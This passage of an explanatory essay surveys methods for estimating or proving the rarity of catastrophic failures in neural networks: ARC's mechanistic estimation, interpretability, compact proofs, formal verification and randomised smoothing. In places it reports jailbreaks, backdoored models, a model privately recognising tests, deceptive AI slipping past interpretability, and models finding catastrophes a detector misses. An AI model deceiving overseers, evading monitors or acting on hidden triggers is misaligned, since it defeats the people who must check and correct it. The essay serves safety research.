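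They tested the algorithms on networks that do use max(0, x), with 256 neurons per layer, and used 17 billion random inputs to find the correct values. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of up to ten million, and sometimes needed less than 1/100 of the computation to reach the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

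The researchers conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas the error from sampling doesn't grow with depth. The comparisons also count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

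#### Rare outputs

The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their four-layer networks so that the output was 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. Direct sampling with that many samples gives little information about probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about two in a million. Sampling would need about six million samples to be as accurate.

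The algorithm remained more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero. One alternative, which fitted a bell curve to the final value as in the two-neuron example, was less accurate than methods that also used the third cumulant. The method is somewhat similar to the extrapolation from internal activity that Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested in 2024, but it takes no samples.

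Developers could also use such estimates in training, because a penalty on the estimated probability of a catastrophe can change the weights even if no catastrophe occurs. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random network with layers of 16 neurons. It learned to do so, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

### From random weights to trained ones

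These results differ from the averages in most deep learning theory because the algorithm examines the weights of one particular network and estimates how that network will behave. But its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over networks with random weights, not yet for trained networks like those that companies release. Training produces weights that would almost never arise by chance. The Alignment Research Center itself says that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its failure probability.

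ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, which proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Random networks are part of the first case. The inductive step would be to update an explanation every time training changes the weights. In a trained network a few high-order cumulants may become important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones to track. ARC has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer when training changes only the weights after that layer. Even a complete result for those networks would be far from covering a language model.

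Wu and colleagues admit that the general conjecture is bold. It would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

#### Tiny networks that resist explanation

Small trained networks show how hard the next step could be. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's smallest example has 10 parameters and takes a list of only two numbers, so it has to find the position of the smaller one. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

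ARC calculated this failure rate from the weights. When the two numbers are close together, the network in effect compares a₀ times the first with a₁ times the second, and a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. These cases form two thin wedges on a graph of all possible pairs and make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of the total, or about one in 13,000. Measuring such a rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

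For a network with 32 parameters, which handles three numbers, ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and thinks it has a more or less full explanation. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. The researchers used what they had learned to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers had no good way to deal with the growing errors in their approximations.

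They could not turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection. Yet the accuracy, 95.3%, is an ordinary average that 10,000 test runs would measure to within about 0.2 percentage points. If estimating it is so difficult for a network with 432 parameters, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion failure in a model with billions of parameters must be a long way off.

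#### The 2026 estimation contest

ARC also asked outsiders to improve its methods for random networks, through a contest on AIcrowd. Entrants had to estimate the average outputs of networks with a fixed amount of computation, using any method, including sampling. When ARC announced the contest, it said that its own methods broke down in deep networks but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

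In Phase 1 the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the most successful methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, the organisers switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. This cut the depth-to-width ratio, on which the conjectured error depends, from 1/8 to 1/64.

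In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, Phase 1 entrant skye_nygaard (2026) reports a public score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The method runs the same specially chosen inputs through every network and multiplies matrices with a faster algorithm. Other entrants may have found better ideas without publishing them. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions a participant who looked at 1,405 graded entries and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all without a public write-up.

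The Phase 1 results count against ARC's expectation, at least for deep and fairly narrow networks. They are weaker evidence about rare failures, because the contest scored only average outputs, and cleverly chosen test inputs may not help reveal a one-in-a-billion event. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer separate prizes for the ideas that most improve understanding, and say that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

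### Computational hardness

A more theoretical objection is that the task is impossible. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least *NP-hard*, so a fast method for it would also solve many problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The Alignment Research Center accepts this but argues that useful estimates are still possible.

Its example is a model that takes a list of true and false values as input and causes a catastrophe whenever they satisfy a certain logical formula. The formula is a set of clauses with three variables each, such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄", and it is satisfied when every clause is true. Finding out whether any input satisfies such a formula is an NP-hard problem called *3-SAT*.

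A random input makes each clause true with probability 7/8. If we presume the clauses are independent, the input satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)ᶜ, where c is now the number of clauses. For 100 clauses, this is about 1.6 in a million. The estimate may be wrong for a particular formula, but it exactly equals the average over all random formulas with 100 clauses, so it is sensible for a formula picked at random.

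Visible structure can improve the estimate. Suppose one variable appears in 20 of the 100 clauses, always without a "not". Half of all inputs make that variable true and so satisfy all 20 clauses, which raises the estimate about sevenfold, to 11.5 in a million. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* has since presented methods that roughly match sampling on random formulas. On another hard problem, estimating the permanent of a random matrix, ARC's methods remain further behind sampling.

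If training had shaped the formula so that many inputs satisfied it, the estimate for a random formula would be much too low. ARC replies that training is an efficient process and must have used some information to select the formula, so a second process running alongside it could collect the same information and correct the estimate. ARC is therefore aiming for estimates that draw on as much information as training did, which is a lower standard than accuracy on every possible program.

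This reply answers the hardness objection well, because the theorem concerns the worst case over all programs, and trained networks may be much easier to analyse. But it shows only that the relevant information passes through the training run. Someone still has to find an algorithm that extracts it with a reasonable amount of compute, and *AlgZoo* gives little reason to expect one soon.

### Imperfect detectors and unknown inputs

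Even a perfect estimate of P(C(M(x)) = 1) is only as good as the detector C. The Alignment Research Center suggests building C from a weaker, trusted AI system that has more time than M, can question M about its plans and can run experiments. If this detector had even a small chance of recognising each catastrophe, the estimate would be too low but could still separate a dangerous model from a safe one. But if M could find catastrophic actions that the detector had no chance of recognising, a dangerous model could get the same estimate as a safe one.

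The detector could also raise false alarms. If harmless actions triggered it more often than a dangerous model failed, the estimate would not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

ARC's proposed remedy is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It would start from an explanation of why M's outputs normally look safe, and flag any output that looked safe for a different reason. In a personal overview of the work, the ARC researcher says that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly set aside for now.

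The results for random networks assume that inputs follow a known bell curve, but nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot. ARC would fit a mathematical model of the inputs to real examples, then calculate from the weights how the network behaves on inputs that follow that model. It is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because nothing has shaped the world's data to look good to developers, as training may have shaped the network.

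For example, suppose inputs are single numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and the network fails on any input above 4. If the true mean is 0, the failure probability is about 3 in 100,000. A sample of 100 inputs will almost certainly contain no failures, but we can use it to estimate the mean to within about 0.1. The failure probability calculated from the fitted curve would then typically be between 2 and 5 in 100,000.

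The calculation works because the inputs actually follow a bell curve. In tests by Jones and colleagues, bell curves forecast rare failures poorly. A fitted model of real prompts could be just as wrong about rare prompts, and then even a perfect analysis of the weights would give a wrong failure rate. ARC also concedes that its estimates could miss a failure triggered by a particular input that the model's developers don't know about or can't produce.

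### A best estimate, not a bound

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods produce best estimates, which can be too low as well as too high. ARC gives an example where a good estimate is certain to be wrong. Suppose a function has N possible inputs. It is equally likely to output 0 on all of them or 1 on exactly one, and no one can find out which in a reasonable time. The sensible estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1 is 1/(2N). The true value is either 0 or 1/N, so half the time the estimate is too low by a factor of two.

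The error for an individual network can be much larger than the typical error. With a typical error of 30%, like the one Wu and colleagues measured for rare outputs, up to 9% of networks could get an estimate of zero when the true probability is not zero. Those would be the worst possible mistakes for a safety case.

Errors may also get worse if developers use the estimates in training. Adjusting a model until its estimated failure probability is low could make the model safer, or could produce weights for which the estimate is wrong. Wu and colleagues point out a related weakness in their training experiment. A mechanistic estimate has a consistent bias that can build up over training, whereas random sampling errors differ at each step and tend to cancel out. The ARC researcher's overview says that the estimator must be robust to a model optimised against it. None of the results so far comes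 with such a guarantee.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks it can manage without a bound because its main worry is a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a harmless model to take by accident, so a model that occasionally chose them would have a much higher failure probability than a harmless one. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of 100 might be good enough to tell the two apart, but not to show that a model's failure rate was below one in a hundred trillion.

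## The case for explanation that people can read

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, even if no person could follow them. Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability want explanations that people can read, so that someone could inspect a model and notice anything dangerous. In the most ambitious version of this plan, they would list every part of a network and show that no part, alone or combined with others, could produce a given failure.

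### Safety by enumeration

In 2022, Anthropic's interpretability researchers wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but nobody knew how to show that. They hoped that listing all of a network's *features*, the concepts it represents internally, might let them show that certain *circuits*, groups of connected features that carry out a computation, did not exist. A complete list might also reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought to test for.

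A list of parts can support a claim about every input because every input goes through the same parts. Suppose a network calculates a dose in milligrams as 5a + 2b, where a and b are features that always lie between 0 and 1. We know without running the network that no input can produce a dose above 7 mg, and no practical number of tests could establish this. But suppose the network also has a feature c, with a weight of 100, that is active on one input in a billion. Tests would almost certainly miss it, and anyone who left it off the list would wrongly conclude that 7 mg was the maximum.

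Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. For now, people can discover a jailbreak only by trying prompts until one works. Amodei thinks looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically.

The main obstacle in 2022 was that individual neurons did not seem to correspond to individual features. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a network stores each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. The network can then fit in more features than it has neurons by using directions that are almost perpendicular. If so, researchers would have to find these directions before they could list the features.

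### How rare a concept can be

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. It takes the model's internal activity x at one point, which is a long list of numbers, and tries to rebuild it as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the f's, averaged over a large sample of text. The penalty keeps most of the f's at zero, so only a few features account for the activity on any one token. People, or another language model, then interpret each feature from the text that activates it.

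Rare concepts hardly affect this average, just as rare failures hardly affect a model's loss. Suppose features for two concepts would each reduce the error by the same amount whenever their concept came up, but one concept comes up once in 1,000 tokens and the other once in a billion. The feature for the common concept reduces the average error a million times as much, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features will tend to represent that concept. A feature for a concept that never comes up in the sample wouldn't reduce the error at all, so training would produce one only by accident.

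*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

Templeton and colleagues then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of working features. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million working features, so its threshold was slightly below one token in 12 million. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, they would expect to need about a billion working features.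 They also expect the amount of training data needed to grow in proportion to the number of features, and the computing required is proportional to features times data. Going from 12 million working features to a billion would therefore take roughly 7,000 times as much computing.

The other 22 million features were "dead", meaning they were inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. By that definition, a good feature that was active on one token in a billion would have a 99% chance of counting as dead. Researchers have since found ways to train large autoencoders with few dead features, but rare concepts must still appear in the training data for the autoencoder to learn them.

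A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. This makes gaps in the list of features less serious, but it also makes the list less useful for ruling things out, because a rare catastrophe might involve only common concepts in an unusual combination. Someone who inspected the features one at a time could then see nothing wrong, even with all the relevant ones on the list. Twelve million features form 72 trillion pairs, and although fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, that still allows combinations much larger than pairs.

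#### What the autoencoder leaves out

The autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The unexplained part, up to 35%, could contain a dangerous feature. The 65% is also an average over ordinary text, and the autoencoders could account for much less of the activity on a rare input.

A newer approach uses no fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They revealed cases where the model internally represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers corroborated their findings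 with other methods.

Words have the advantage that they can express combinations and rare concepts that have no feature of their own. But training again minimises an average error and doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions. Each description also covers only one moment of the model's activity, so even a perfect set wouldn't list everything the model could do.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

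An explanation that makes sense to people can be wrong. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

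*Compact proofs* are a much stricter test, because a false explanation generally won't help anyone prove how a network behaves. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried them on Max-of-K, a task in which a network reads K numbers and must output the largest. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, each with a single layer. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

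The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. If each list has four numbers and each number has 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists to check. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows 64-fold with each number added to the list, and the proof requires no understanding of the network.

Someone who understands the network can write a shorter proof. These transformers give the most weight to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. The proof can therefore focus on whether the largest number gets enough weight, and assume the worst case for details it doesn't check. If it had to cover only the largest number, the last number and one other number, there would be at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations.

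A shorter proof usually gives a looser bound, because it assumes the least favourable values for all the details it leaves unchecked, and those values may never occur together. Gross and colleagues found that the bound was tighter when the explanation behind the proof was more faithful to the network, so they could grade an explanation by how short a proof and how tight a bound it allowed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations in interpretability, points out that the same test works for an explanation of this kind from any source, and cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025.

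The largest difficulty was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation captures the main pattern in a table of weights and leaves small deviations that look like noise. Suppose 10,000 deviations each move the output up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total will typically be about 1. A proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way, which gives 100. Large models have many layers in which such errors can build up. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to give up worst-case proof for heuristic estimates of the typical case, which is the approach ARC has taken.

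Like PAC-Bayes bounds, these proofs are rigorous but limit only an average. A network proved right on at least 99% of the 16.8 million lists could still be wrong on 168,000 of them, and the proof may not identify which. Because there are so few lists, a proven accuracy above 99.999994% would rule out any error. With a catastrophe detector, a similar proof could in principle bound a chatbot's failure probability, but the bound would have to be tight to one part in a billion or better, for a network vastly larger than any of these transformers.

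### Two teams change course

Some of the field's leading researchers no longer expect complete explanation to provide assurance any time soon. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued this in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), because current methods are noisy and a model might be able to get round them. Nanda thinks people came to see interpretability as the one reliable way to detect deception partly because they judged it less strictly than methods that study only a model's behaviour. Nanda considers neither approach highly reliable and therefore recommends that developers combine them, for example by using interpretability alongside tests that tempt a model into revealing its intentions.

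Nanda's team later announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. Nanda favours tools such as the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are boring but "actually work". But researchers normally need examples of what a probe should detect, and these may be hard to get for a failure that has never happened.

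Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better and supports monitors that Anthropic already uses. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

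Lindsey gives reasons for the change besides difficulty. Recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss problems. Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved in ways that needed investigation, and interpretability can help establish what a model was "thinking" at the time. These are good reasons to work on monitoring and investigation, but they don't show that full explanation is impossible.

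### Reading the neurons directly

Others think that full explanation has become more realistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons too soon. Cammarata helped to find the original evidence for superposition and now believes that the field misread it. In the last layer of an improved version of the old image classifier, 99% to 100% of the neurons are easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions of each neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

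If this is right, the problem of an incomplete dictionary largely goes away, because a network's neurons form a finite list that anyone with the weights can count. Researchers would still have to describe each neuron correctly. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so leaving 2% to 4% of them unexplained would mean 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model, to test how good such descriptions can be. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped it write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. This is some of the best evidence that a readable explanation can lead researchers to inputs more extreme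 than any they have seen.

But those inputs were stronger cases of something the description already covered. A rare failure might come from a second role that the description omits. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado mode". They also find that descriptions are most precise when a neuron is strongly active and least precise when it is weakly active. They argue that weak activity matters little, because removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

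A 2.9% rise in loss is large compared with the effect of rare failures on the average. If the loss was 2 nats per token, the rise would be 0.058 nats, about three million times what the 20-nat error that occurs once in a billion words would add. The weak activations could therefore matter enormously on a few inputs. Larger models may also be harder to explain in full. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

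The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire results but asks whether they would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and character strings known to make models behave strangely. Explanations are most valuable on inputs like these, where past behaviour is a poor guide.

Some evidence comes from models with deliberately hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models altered by further training, including some with *backdoors*, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger appears. By comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, they could find neurons behind the new behaviour and help an auditor identify it. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge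 seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test of the model's answers could easily miss. A backdoor is a good stand-in for a rare failure, but these auditors could compare the model with a version that lacked the backdoor. There might be no such clean version if a dangerous flaw arose during a model's original training.

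## The case for formal proof

The compact proofs for Max-of-K accounted for every possible input but bounded only an average. *Formal verification* requires a stronger result, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification on every input in a stated set. The proof is impossible if the system violates the specification on even one input in that set.

Advocates of formal proof think nothing weaker can give high confidence in the safety of a dangerous system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, a problem that a proof avoids because it doesn't depend on who is searching.

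### Interval bounds on a tiny network

The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*. It starts from the range of values that each input can take and works out, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = a + b

Suppose that an output above 2.5 counts as a failure. The calculation takes three steps:

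1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2.
2. Taking the maximum with zero puts a and b between 0 and 2.
3. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 4.

This bound covers infinitely many inputs. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), computing such bounds takes only about as much work as running the network twice. But a limit of 4 doesn't rule out a failure, even though y never exceeds 2. The limit is too high because the method adds the maximum of each neuron without accounting for the input they share, x₂. The value of a can reach 2 only if x₂ is 1, and b can reach 2 only if x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once.

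These errors build up with depth. Suppose one layer turns two numbers, p and q, into p + q and p − q, and the next layer takes half the sum and half the difference of those, which gives back p and q exactly. (Adding large constants keeps the neurons positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing.) If p and q can each vary by 1 in either direction, the intervals extend 2 in either direction after the first layer and (2 + 2)/2 = 2 after the second. Each pair of layers doubles the width of the intervals even though p and q are unchanged, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

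Training can tighten interval bounds. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that these bounds can be quite weak for networks in general. But when they trained networks to do well even on the worst outputs the intervals allowed, training changed the networks until the bounds were tight. The intervals are very loose at the start, which can make training unstable, so *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that mixes in tighter bounds early on.

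### Tighter bounds and branching

Most networks have not had such training, so verifiers need better bounds. One improvement is to bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. When z lies between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never above z/2 + 1. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The limit falls from 4 to 3 because the lines keep track of x₂, which cancels out. It is still above 2.5.

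*Branching* closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. Each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged:

- If a is off, y equals b, which is at most 2.
- If a is on and b is off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If both are on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

So no input causes a failure. Researchers call a method like this *complete* because, given enough time, it will either prove the property or find a counterexample. The number of cases can double with every neuron, so 100 neurons could produce 10³⁰ cases. Verifiers therefore calculate a bound for each case and split the case further only if the bound is inconclusive. In the example, the case where a is off did not need to be split.

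This often saves a great deal of work. But verification is NP-complete, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues say in *Clip-and-Verify*, so no method is likely to be fast on every network.

### What verifiers can prove now

An annual competition compares the leading verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 of them did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table lists some of the tasks.

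| Task | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | The controller is stable throughout a region | About 30 seconds on average |
| Screening questions to a chatbot | 4,000 | The label is right throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings | 20 seconds |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys given rules over ranges of five inputs | 116 seconds |
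| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
| Recognising objects from a robot's camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves very slightly, for example by 0.01 mm | About 3.5 minutes on average |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly | 20 minutes on average |

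GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as the largest of these networks. The image transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models, but they had only two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

We can't infer from the winner's 94% how often verification would work on a randomly chosen network, because entrants vote on which sets of problems to include. Progress from year to year is also hard to measure because the number of sets changes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same verifier won with 2,575 solved problems, but the main track had 16 sets then and has 24 now. The latest second-place verifier solved 3,108 problems, and a two-person team built it in two months with Claude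 Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with some of the best current methods. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best one for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel classified 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly. For 66% of test images, its label was correct and was proven to stay the same under every allowed change. For changes of up to 8/255, the same design scored 57% and 35%. The winning verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems for these six networks within 1,000 seconds each.

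The 66% is itself an average over test images, so it doesn't guarantee a proof for any particular new image. Given enough time, one could run the verifier on each new image, but a proof would show that the label is stable without showing that it is right. For example, a verifier might well prove that a classifier labels the portrait of Thomas Bayes a cloak under every pixel change within the limit.

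Verifiers can also make mistakes. They often treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. Some test problems contain hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. In the long run, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Turning an average into a guarantee

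*Randomised smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*) builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f without analysing the network. To classify an image, g adds random noise to every pixel, runs f on many noisy copies, and takes the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose there are two possible labels, and f labels noisy copies of an image x "stop sign" with probability p, where p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g will then label every image within a distance

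R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x "stop sign" too. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels.

If σ is 0.5 and f gets 99% of noisy copies right, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 1 could change one value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each. The 99% is an average over random noise, but the guarantee covers every change within the radius, including those an attacker designs.

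The proof works by finding the worst f consistent with the 99%. An attacker who changes the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d without changing its shape. We know f fails on 1% of the original cloud, but not where. The failures would do the most damage at the edge the cloud moves towards, because the moved cloud is much denser there than the original. So in the worst case, f fails on everything more than 2.33 standard deviations from the original centre in that direction, and nowhere else.

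If d is 1, the cloud moves by two standard deviations. The failures begin only 0.33 standard deviations from its new centre, so f fails on 37% of the copies. The majority vote is still correct because f succeeds on the other 63%. The vote is tied when d is 1.16, which is the radius R.

One design choice that makes this possible is to replace f with a vote, g, which gives the right answer even if f fails on nearly half the copies. The guarantee applies only to g, and f may be as fragile as before.

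The other method is to use noise with a known distribution, so that we also know how an attack changes that distribution. In the example, moving the cloud by a distance of 1 produces a KL divergence of 2 nats. An arbitrary shift of 2 nats can raise a failure probability from one in a billion to 11.4%, but if the shift only moves a bell curve, the probability can rise to at most about 3 in 100,000. This calculation isn't available for a chatbot, because nobody can say in advance how the distribution of its prompts will change.

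Cohen and colleagues have to estimate p by sampling, so their guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. They use 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence. If 99,100 copies get the same label, p is at least 99% at that confidence level. Even if all 100,000 do, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and a radius of 6σ would take about seven billion copies. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the images harder to recognise.

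The method was the first certified defence shown to work on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One version of g classified 67% of test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a guarantee for every change up to a distance of 0.5. For a distance of 3, the best version achieved only 12%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. The guaranteed region is always round. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that give regions of other shapes, but somebody still has to choose a shape that contains the changes that matter.

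### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof from classifiers to AI systems that act in the world. They call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

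Suppose an AI system balances a power grid. The world model would describe demand, the weather, and how the grid responds to each switch. The specification might limit the chance of a major blackout to one in 10,000 per year. The guarantee could be a proof that covers every input or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept estimates of that limit if they become reliable as computing power increases. Ideally, they would have the public deliberate about how much risk to accept.

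The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this since 2024 through a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026, the current director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and on applying them first to cybersecurity.

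After two years, the programme had funded a lot of tool-building, but Ammann presents no finished AI system with a safety guarantee. The best success she cites is older and concerns ordinary software. In HACMS, a US military research programme, verified components withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

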